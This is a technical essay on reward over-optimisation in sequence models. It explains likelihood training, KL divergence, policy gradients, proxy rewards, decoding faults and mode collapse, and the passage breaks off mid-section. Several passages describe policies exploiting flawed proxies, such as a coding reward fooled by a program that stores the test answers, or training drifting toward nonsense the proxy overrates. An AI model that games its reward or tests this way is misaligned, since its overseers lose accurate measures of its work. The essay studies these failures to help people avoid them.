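# Reward over-optimisation in sequence models: pursuing a reward without losing what was learned from data

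## Likelihood training, rewards and divergence: the terms needed

A sequence model assigns a probability to every sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary and generates new sequences by sampling from those probabilities. The symbols, called tokens, may be pieces of words, musical notes or the characters of a chemical formula. Developers often train such a model in two stages. They first fit it to many examples so that its outputs resemble them. They then tune it to raise a numerical score, called the reward, for some quality that the examples did not teach well enough. During tuning, the reward can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

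The reference model, written π_ref, is the model after training on data, and its parameters stay fixed. The policy, written π, starts as an exact copy of the reference model and changes during reward training.

### Next-token probabilities and the likelihood loss

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so no model can store a probability for each. The chain rule of probability removes the need. It splits the probability of a whole sequence y into a product of next-token probabilities:

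π(y) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model then only has to output a distribution over the next token given the tokens so far. Suppose a melody model gives C a probability of 0.4 as the first note, E a probability of 0.3 after C, and G a probability of 0.5 after C and E. The melody C–E–G then has probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. This factorisation is exact, so any error in the 0.06 comes from errors in the three factors.

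Likelihood training adjusts the parameters to make the training sequences more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning language models, writes the loss as the negative log-probability of each token given its predecessors, summed over the sequence and averaged over the data. For C–E–G the loss is 0.92 + 1.20 + 0.69 = 2.81 in natural logarithms. The training signal is very dense because every position in every training sequence supplies a correct token to predict. It is also local, since no term in the loss scores whether the whole sequence is a good melody.

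### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.69. If one has a 99% probability, the entropy falls to 0.06. A model that always produces the same sequence has an entropy of zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken over samples from the one written first:

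KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Setting P to the distribution of the data and Q to the model gives the identity that *Triple-to-Text* (2019), a paper on generating sentences from database records, uses to describe ordinary training:

KL(P ‖ π) = −Σ P(y) log π(y) − H(P)

The first term on the right is the likelihood loss. The second depends only on the data, so minimising the loss also minimises the forward KL divergence, from the data to the model. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) derives the same result for fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the result covers later supervised stages as well as the initial one.

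*Stability as a Liability* (2026) concludes from this identity that likelihood training places no direct constraint on the model outside the sequences in the data. There is an indirect constraint because probabilities sum to one, so any probability the model assigns to sequences outside the data leaves less for those in the data and raises the loss. But the probability assigned outside the data affects the loss only through its total, which is the same whether it goes to a passable melody or to noise.

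KL divergence is not symmetric. In reward training, "reverse" KL means KL(π ‖ π_ref), averaged over the policy's samples, and "forward" KL means KL(π_ref ‖ π), averaged over the reference model's samples.

| | Reference (A / B) | Policy (A / B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy almost drops B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Policy takes up B, rare before | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

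If the policy in the top row drops B, the forward divergence becomes infinite, because the reference model still produces B half the time and the policy gives it probability zero. The reverse divergence rises only to 0.69, because it is an average over the policy's samples, which never include B.

*Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines* (2018) gives the general rule that forward KL heavily penalises a model for underestimating the probability of the data, and reverse KL for overestimating it. Forward KL is therefore commonly called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". These labels describe the compromise each direction favours when a model cannot match its target exactly. If it can, both directions reach zero at the same point. As Lambert notes, reward training mostly uses reverse KL to measure how far the policy has moved. By the arithmetic above, a policy can lose half its repertoire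 while this measure remains modest.

### Generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where an agent chooses actions to collect reward. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) treated generating melodies and molecules as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the list of tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a next-token model is a policy. The environment is unusually simple because the next state is always the current list with the chosen token appended.

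With language models, the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, so many implementations treat the whole response as a single action. With one final reward, this leads to the same update as treating each token as an action, because the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The aim is to maximise J, the average reward of sequences that the policy samples. The obstacle is that a reward often has no slope to follow. A program passes its tests or fails them, and no derivative connects the verdict to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods get round this with a piece of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward then becomes an average over samples, which a computer can estimate by generating some. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason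 with Tools* (2026) gives the usual form, here without the prompt:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

E is the average over the policy's samples. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, and Aₜ, the advantage, sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, every token receives the sequence's reward as its Aₜ. Current methods first subtract a baseline from the reward, which reduces noise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25. The correct answer gets +0.75 and the others −0.25 each, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four are wrong,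 every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient.

Likelihood training and policy gradients both use the gradient that makes given tokens more likely. Likelihood training applies it to sequences from the data, all weighted equally, while a policy gradient applies it to sequences sampled from the policy and weights them by reward. A policy gradient can therefore strengthen only what the policy already produces at least occasionally. Its formula includes neither the data nor the reference model, so nothing in it preserves skills that the reward does not measure, and the updates can damage them.

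### Proxy rewards and the order of training

The true reward is the quality that the developers want, such as a pleasing melody, a helpful answer or a program that works. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Some proxies are rules written by hand, like the music theory rules that Jaques and colleagues used. Language models now mostly use two other kinds.

A learned reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a different output layer, that developers train on human comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and σ is the logistic function. If response 1 scores one point higher, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference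 between the scores, so the scale has no natural zero and no score that means "good enough". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call a reward model "always a proxy", limited in how well it can fit human feedback and vulnerable to inputs that exploit its errors.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's output. The program extracts the final number from a mathematical solution and compares it with the known answer, or runs generated code against unit tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes training on such rewards as the standard paradigm for tuning language models after pretraining. Papers disagree about how far these checks avoid the proxy problem. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the rewards reliable and says that the policy cannot directly manipulate them, whereas *Crossing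 the Reward Bridge* (2025) points to faulty extraction and matching of answers. The more cautious view seems right, if only because a check covers so little. Lambert's example of a coding reward tests a Fibonacci function at 0, 1 and 10, so a program that only stored those three answers would receive the full reward.

Reward training comes late in a longer process. Pretraining fits a language model by likelihood to a very large corpus, mostly web text. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to prompts with good responses, after which the model answers a question where before it might have continued with more questions. Reward training follows. Lambert traces how the proportions have shifted:

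- InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.
- Tülu 3, an open recipe of 2024 from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts.
- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of January 2025, alternated supervised and reward stages. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath.
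- Several recipes of 2026 train specialist models separately, with extensive reinforcement learning for each, and then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do.

For language models, "the model as trained on data" usually means the model after supervised fine-tuning, but some developers use an earlier checkpoint from the reward training. With such checkpoints, a policy can stay close to the latest one in each of several rounds and still end up far from what the model learned from data.

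### Three kinds of damage

Over-optimisation, in the strict sense, occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. For example, a melody model rewarded for ending phrases on the home note may come to play little else, so its score rises while listeners lose interest. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy's improvement on the proxy is real and may carry over fully to new prompts, but the proxy does not accurately measure the true reward.

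Distribution collapse is the concentration of the policy's outputs on a few sequences. It can happen even when the reward has no flaw. If the melody model found the tune that listeners like best and played it every time, proxy and true reward would both be at their maximum, but the model would be useless as a source of melodies. Korbak and colleagues stress this distinction between collapse and a flawed reward. They also consider the objection that translation and summarisation may need only a single best output. They reply that a full distribution also represents the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. This reply is convincing for systems that sample many answers or report their confidence, but less so for a translator that shows only one sentence.

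Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model gained in earlier training and that the reward does not measure. InstructGPT's developers saw performance fall on public language benchmarks and changed the training objective to correct this. Forgetting can occur even when the reward is perfect and the outputs are varied. For example, a melody model tuned only on major keys could still write varied, pleasing melodies in those keys but lose the ability to write in minor ones. Supervised fine-tuning also causes forgetting, so forgetting alone does not show that the reward is at fault.

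Over-optimisation and loss of variety can occur in the same training run, but distinguishing them matters because they need different remedies. A more accurate reward reduces over-optimisation but does not stop the policy from being pulled towards a single best output, and a policy with varied outputs may still be optimising the wrong reward.

Jaques and colleagues designed their method for cases where neither the data nor the reward is fully reliable. Data contain biases and may fail to convey the rules of a domain, and hand-written rewards are incomplete. The method therefore penalises the policy for its KL divergence from the reference model, an approach that later work on language models widely adopted. How large the penalty should be, and whether it preserves the right behaviour, depends on the fault the reward is meant to correct. The practical problem throughout is how to use the reward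 to teach the model what the data did not, without losing what it learned from them.

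## Diagnosing a likelihood-trained model: which faults call for a reward

Reward training can damage what the model learned from data, so it makes sense only for faults that safer remedies do not fix. Better data, a larger model, or a different decoding method (the rule that turns next-token probabilities into an output) can fix many of the faults people find in likelihood-trained models.

### Errors that build up along a sequence

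During likelihood training the model predicts each token from a real prefix, but during generation it uses a prefix that it produced itself. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes how an early mistake can leave the model with a prefix unlike any in its training data. Its next prediction is then more likely to be wrong as well, a problem researchers call exposure bias.

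Long sequences are hard to get right even without exposure bias. If a model chooses an acceptable token 99% of the time, a sequence of 200 tokens is free of errors with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per token, the figure is 82%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant and that one bad token spoils the whole sequence. The last assumption is often too strict, because a text with one awkward word can still be good. The first two may be too optimistic, because under exposure bias one error makes the next more likely.

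In the worst case, the model never recovers, and every token after the first mistake is bad. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 200-token sequence then contains about 19 bad tokens on average, against 0.2 if errors are independent. At 400 tokens, the averages are 71 and 0.4. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad tokens in the worst case. The classical error bound in imitation learning, the study of how to copy an expert's decisions from recorded examples, is quadratic in sequence length for the same reason.

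Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this bound is too pessimistic for the loss that language models use. The classical analysis counts mistakes at each step and then assumes the worst about their consequences. But the log loss, summed over tokens, is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, so minimising it fits the distribution over whole sequences. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they bound the loss in total reward by

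8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward a sequence can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate models, n is the number of example sequences and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The classical bound has an extra factor H, the sequence length. If every token can earn one point, R equals H, so the new bound grows linearly with length, while the classical bound grows quadratically. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the task got longer. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

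Human writers are not deterministic, and the guarantee is weaker for experts who make random choices. The number of examples needed can still grow with the square of the sequence length if every token can earn a point, but the bound again does not depend on length if the whole sequence earns a single score between 0 and 1, as in most reward training of language models.

All of this assumes that some candidate model matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They construct cases in which the best available model has an error of at most ε², measured as a squared distance between distributions over whole sequences, while next-token training returns a model whose error grows with the sequence length H, as ε²H. Any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this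 weakness in the worst case. They call this limit the next-token prediction barrier. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but the method that does so is impractical. For a simple class of models, they also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with length altogether.

Together, the two papers suggest that compounding error comes mainly from a model that is too weak for its data, or from too little data. Someone whose model's outputs get worse with length should therefore try a larger model or more long examples before adding a reward. However, the theorems cover worst cases and can't be used to determine how far a particular network is from matching its data.

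Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed, is a change to training that also needs no reward. Before each token, the training program randomly gives the model either the real previous token or one that the model predicted. The share of predicted tokens rises as training proceeds. On image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a score for word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing the predicted tokens with random ones gave 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise alone. Training only on the model's own tokens lowered the score to 11.2.

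One flaw in the method may help explain that last figure. The target is always the real next token, even when the generated prefix has made it wrong. If the real caption is "a man rides a horse" and the model has written "a horse", the target is still "rides", so the model is trained to write "a horse rides a horse". Another drawback of the standard version, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out, is that it must generate tokens one after another during training, whereas ordinary likelihood training can process all positions of a sequence at once.

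### Loops and dull text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several candidate sequences in parallel and keeps those with the highest total probability. Both can produce very poor text, even from a good model. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model of that year, continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens.

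| Text | Ends in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

The loops arise because each time a phrase occurs, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it. Once the repeat is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding always chooses it. The very low perplexities also distinguish such text from human writing, which rarely stays with the most predictable word for long. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious.

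Plain sampling avoids the loops but often produces incoherent text, because tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability and these add up. If unsuitable tokens share 2% of the probability at every step, a 200-token text avoids all of them only 1.8% of the time. Nucleus sampling removes most of this tail. At each step it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches a threshold p, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and samples from them. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.06, a threshold of 0.95 keeps those three and drops the rest. The set grows to hundreds of tokens when hundreds of continuations are reasonable. Sharpening the distribution too far brings the loops back. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, 0.78% of outputs looped. Also lowering the temperature to 0.7, which shifts probability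 towards the likeliest tokens, raised this to 8.86%.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, object that a new decoding rule does not correct the model's faulty probabilities. They found that a likelihood-trained model's top prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real next word. This comparison overstates the fault. If real text repeats a word 60% of the time and the model gives a repeated word 60% probability at every position, the model is exactly right, yet its top prediction is always a repeat. The plain-sampling figure above also suggests that GPT-2's distribution as a whole did not give loops too much probability.

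A better argument for changing the model is that some tasks suit sampling badly. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) found that sampling gave poor text in directed tasks, where the input largely fixes the output, as in summarisation. For such cases Welleck and colleagues add an unlikelihood loss to the usual one:

−α Σ log(1 − π(c | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

The sum covers the tokens c that the model should avoid at step t, and α sets its weight. In the simplest version, these are all the earlier tokens in the text except the correct next one. A second version lets the model write a continuation and penalises tokens in any repeated four-word phrase. After training with both, the share of repeated four-word phrases under greedy decoding fell from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original's in 82% of comparisons.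 They preferred it to text from nucleus sampling in 59%, which was not statistically significant, though a smaller group of language researchers did so in 83%.

The version that penalises the model's own continuations is close to reward training, because a rule finds faults in generated text and the update makes them less likely. It stayed safe because it ran for only 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary updates on the data. Both experiments used small models by present standards, so their loop rates are weak evidence about a current system. A tuner has to count loops at the temperature and output length users will get.

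### When the most probable output is bad

A translation model's most probable output can be much worse than the one beam search finds. Beam search only approximates the most probable output, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, compared it with an exact search that always finds the true maximum. Adding a token can only lower a sequence's probability, so the exact search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. On 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8%, and BLEU fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. With a larger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

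This can happen because, by the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that the model gives probability 0.001 to stopping immediately, and that each token of a good 40-token translation has probability 0.8. The good translation has probability 0.8⁴⁰, about 0.00013, so the empty output is more than seven times as probable. Many other good translations exist, but they share the remaining probability.

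Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that a model's most probable output reveals little about what it usually produces. They drew 1,000 samples for each input from translation models for three language pairs. Depending on the pair and direction, between 3% and 33% of inputs had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those inputs averaged 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. In most cases the samples matched human translations well in length and word statistics, while beam search outputs were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz conclude that many faults blamed on likelihood training come at least partly from searching for the most probable output.

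Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples, scores each by its average similarity to the others, and returns the one with the highest average. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so its average is low. With 30 samples and METEOR, another overlap score, as the similarity measure, this method scored 26.0 on new text for language pairs with little training data, compared with 24.3 for beam search. For English and German, which had plenty of training data, it scored 34.4, compared with 37.1 for beam search.

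The two findings are compatible, since an output can be both the single most probable one and very rare. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should judge the whole distribution but asks what causes the bad maximum. Length explains only part of it. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided each score by the translation's length, exact search recovered to 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, but beam search without this correction still scored 37.0. Whatever the cause, a bad maximum is no reason for a tuner to introduce a reward if ordinary samples are good.

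### A loss that counts the wrong things

The likelihood loss does not weight tokens by importance. If the model gives probability 0.5 to the correct token, the loss is 0.69 whether that token is a "not" that reverses the meaning of a medical instruction or an adjective that could be left out. Researchers use the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between what the loss measures and what users want.

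Likelihood training is weakest at teaching properties of the whole sequence. A model that matched its data perfectly would reproduce them all, but an imperfect model improves where the loss falls fastest. Suppose that 95% of the melodies in the data end on the home note, but only 60% of the model's do. Correcting this lowers the loss by about 0.33 per melody. Reducing the loss by 0.01 per note over a 200-note melody lowers it by 2, six times as much, and a listener might not notice the difference. Jaques and colleagues describe the result as text that has correct spelling and punctuation but drifts from topic to topic, and melodies that lack a theme. Their own likelihood-trained models also repeated notes and wrote invalid molecules.

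Two of the experiments above measured this mismatch. In the captioning study, dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, improved the likelihood but reduced BLEU-4 from 28.8 to 28.1. Welleck and colleagues compared two models with almost the same perplexity, 25.6 and 25.4. Under beam search, 52% of the first model's four-word phrases were repeats, compared with 2% of the second's. Someone who chooses between saved versions of a model by their loss may therefore pick the wrong one. Choosing by the quality of generated samples takes little extra work and needs no reward training.

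If a program can check the missing property, the tuner can also generate outputs and discard the failures. On average, this takes 1.7 attempts per accepted melody at a 60% success rate and 100 at 1%. Objective mismatch is the clearest case for a reward, because the fault is in what the loss measures, and more data of the same kind corrects it only slowly. The case is strongest when the model sometimes produces the property, but too rarely for filtering to be practical.

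### Probability spread over outputs that never occur

Forward KL divergence is mass-covering, so a model too simple to match its data covers them by also assigning probability to other sequences. Suppose the data contain only the pairs AA and BB, equally often, and the model has to draw both tokens independently from one distribution. The best fit gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so half of what the model generates is AB or BA, which never occur in the data.

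A reward for valid pairs would correct this by eliminating the variety. If the model writes A with probability p, the share of valid pairs is p² + (1 − p)², which reaches 100% only when the model always writes AA or always writes BB. The distribution collapses because of the model's limits, not because of a flaw in the reward. A larger model is the right remedy, because a model that could condition the second token on the first would produce pairs that are both valid and varied.

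Real networks have limits of this kind. The final layer of a language model computes tens of thousands of token scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot produce some next-token distributions. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a known source of error in the probabilities, and proves that discarding all tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has non-zero true probability. This gives a theoretical reason why truncation methods like nucleus sampling work. However, the guarantee covers only single tokens, and a sequence of individually possible tokens can still be nonsense.

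Dirty data make the spreading of probability worse. A model that gives zero probability to a single garbled document in the training set has an infinite loss, however well it fits everything else. Rohatgi and colleagues note that minimising the log loss can therefore mean choosing an arbitrarily bad model over a good one. Removing garbled documents takes less work than training the model to stop imitating them.

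### Faithful copying and confident guessing

A model that fits its data perfectly still reproduces the data's prejudices and false statements, and a lower loss means a more faithful copy. Some definitions of error don't count these faults. *Innovation* (2026) uses a theoretical framework in which a fact is anything that the distribution of documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, and a copied falsehood counts as a fact. Testing for these faults requires comparing outputs with the world rather than with the corpus.

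Clean data do not guarantee true outputs either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this by turning a language model into a classifier of true and false statements. Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test mixes valid statements and random false ones in equal parts. If the classifier accepts a fraction f of the false statements, the model must generate false statements with probability of at least f, because each accepted one has a probability above 1/|E|. False statements make up half the test, so these mistakes add only f/2 to the classifier's error rate. After accounting for valid statements that the classifier rejects, the bound is

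generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the model and the data in the total probability of the accepted statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how many the model never saw. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday when asked to answer only if it knew. This was an informal check on a model that is now old, but it shows that scale alone had not removed the fault by then.

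The bound applies to a model that answers as its data would, so it does not cover one that always says "I don't know". A reward could train a model to admit ignorance, but the usual verifiable reward trains it to guess. That reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score higher on average only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, and the same arithmetic holds for a training reward.

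For facts that follow no pattern, better data help only by including each fact more often. Better data directly fix copied falsehoods and prejudices, as long as someone can find these in the corpus. A reward is useful when people can recognise a fault in an output but cannot remove its source from a corpus of billions of documents. However, the reward may also reduce the variety of outputs. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

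### Choosing between data, decoding and a reward

One inexpensive test separates most of these cases. The tuner draws about 30 plain samples per prompt from the reference model and asks people to judge them alongside some training examples and the output users currently receive.

| What the judges find | First remedy | When to use a reward |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples have the same fault | Correct or filter the data | The fault is easy to recognise but too widespread to remove |
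| Most samples are good, but users receive bad output | Change the decoding method | Not needed |
| A few samples are good | Generate several and select one | Selection costs too much for every request |
| No sample is good | Add relevant data or use a larger model | Only after good samples begin to appear |

The last row holds because a policy gradient needs some good samples to reinforce. Thirty samples are enough to detect a useful rate of success. If one output in 20 is good, thirty samples have a 79% chance of including at least one good output. If one in 1,000 is good, the chance is 3%, and most of the reward training would run without any signal.

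Eikema and Aziz's translation results illustrate the third row. On text like the training data, a single sample scored 25.9 METEOR on average. Using the human translation to choose the best of 30 samples raised this to 34.8, and minimum Bayes risk decoding, which does not use the human translation, reached 30.2. Decoding alone therefore recovered about half of the possible gain. A better way of recognising good translations could add the other half, whether it selects among outputs or serves as a reward. The 34.8 figure is generous, because choosing the highest of 30 imperfect scores also favours translations that METEOR overrates.

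A proposed proxy reward can be tested on the same samples before any training. People compare the highest-scoring sample from each set of 30 with samples chosen at random. If they do not prefer the highest-scoring samples, training on that proxy would optimise its errors.

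## What happens when only the reward is optimised

Training that maximises a proxy reward without any constraint can ruin the model, even if the proxy ranks the reference model's samples correctly. The damage occurs because the policy concentrates on outputs that were already likely, exploits errors in the proxy, and drifts in properties that the proxy does not measure.

### The optimum is a single sequence

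The average reward J is a weighted average of the rewards r(y), and the weights are the policy's probabilities:

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

If one sequence has the highest reward, the policy that maximises the average reward J produces that sequence every time, because giving any probability to another sequence lowers the average. Such a distribution is called a point mass. Suppose that three melodies earn rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. A policy that plays them equally often averages 0.99, while one that plays only the first averages 1.00. The second policy scores higher, although it has lost two melodies that are almost as good. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same J, so keeping more than one does not improve the score.

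Optimising only the reward leads to collapse even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues add that better exploration does not prevent this, because the optimum is the same even if training samples uniformly from all possible sequences. They also list published reports of less fluent or less varied output after reward training, in tasks including translation, story generation, dialogue and code.

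A model that answers prompts maximises its reward by always giving the same response to a given prompt. That may suffice for translation or summarisation, as Korbak and colleagues concede, but the samples then no longer show the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to 1912 as the date of an event and 30% to 1913, and that these probabilities are accurate. It is right 58% of the time if it samples its answers in those proportions, but 70% of the time if it always answers 1912. Maximising even a perfectly accurate reward therefore removes the uncertainty from the model's samples. It also defeats methods such as minimum Bayes risk decoding, because 30 identical samples provide no more information than one.

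Another objection to relying on a single output is that the most likely output of a model trained on data is often poor. This objection doesn't apply to a model optimised only for reward if the reward is perfect and training reaches the optimum, because the most likely output is then the best one by definition.

### Likely outputs gain the most

Real training stops long before it reaches a point mass, so a tuner also needs to know what happens on the way. In the simplest case, the policy chooses among a few complete outputs. Each output i has its own adjustable score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Adding up the effects on J gives

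∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The term in brackets is the output's advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The gradient on an output is therefore its probability times its advantage, so when two outputs have the same reward, the more likely one gets the larger update.

Suppose that outputs A and B both earn 1 and output C earns 0. They start with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, so J is 0.40, and the advantages are 0.60, 0.60 and −0.40. The gradients are 0.18 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.24 for C. With a step size of 2, two updates have this effect:

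| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0) | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| After one update | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 3.8 |
| After two updates | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 5.1 |

J has risen from 0.40 to 0.77, and almost all of the gain has gone to A.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule that, under continuous training, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an output's probability and a is its advantage. They call the resulting divergence exponential, which is a stronger claim than their equation supports. In the example, the advantage of A and B equals the probability of C, so it shrinks as C disappears. A's probability still approaches 1, but the ratio of A to B eventually grows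 only about as fast as the square root of the training time. If every output earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the exact gradient would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show the effect in a trained network. In one, a policy moved through a grid to either of two end points with the same reward. One could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. Under GRPO, the policy reached both early in training, but almost all of its final samples went to the end point with more paths, despite an entropy bonus. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its end point occurred in the group of samples, the policy continued to reach both. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the change removes the factor pᵢ and little else. On a set of causal puzzles with many valid answers, the same correction raised the share of valid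 answers that the model could produce from 16% to 44%, with a KL penalty in both runs.

Concentration can also favour the wrong output. A mediocre output with probability 0.3 and advantage 0.2 has a gradient of 0.06, while an excellent output with probability 0.001 and advantage 0.9 has a gradient of 0.0009. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated this with next-token distributions from a translation model with a 30,715-token vocabulary. One target token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and the rest earned 0. After 100,000 REINFORCE updates, the average entropy had fallen from about 3 to 0.001, so the policy was almost deterministic. But the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability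 hardly rose even after a million updates.

In theory, the policy collapses onto the best sequence, but in practice it may collapse onto one that is merely good and common among the reference model's samples. The share of those samples that are good therefore matters even when it is above zero, because it affects which good outputs remain after training.

### Outputs that the proxy overrates

Developers usually fit or check a proxy reward on ordinary samples from a model trained on data, and the proxy may be badly wrong on other kinds of output. Suppose a good summary scores 0.7, but one in 10,000 samples from the reference model is nonsense that scores 1.0. A check of 1,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of including any of this nonsense, yet the policy that maximises the proxy produces nothing else. Training can also lead the policy to nonsense gradually. If cutting a sentence short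 raises the score slightly, training reinforces the cut, and later samples may cut more.

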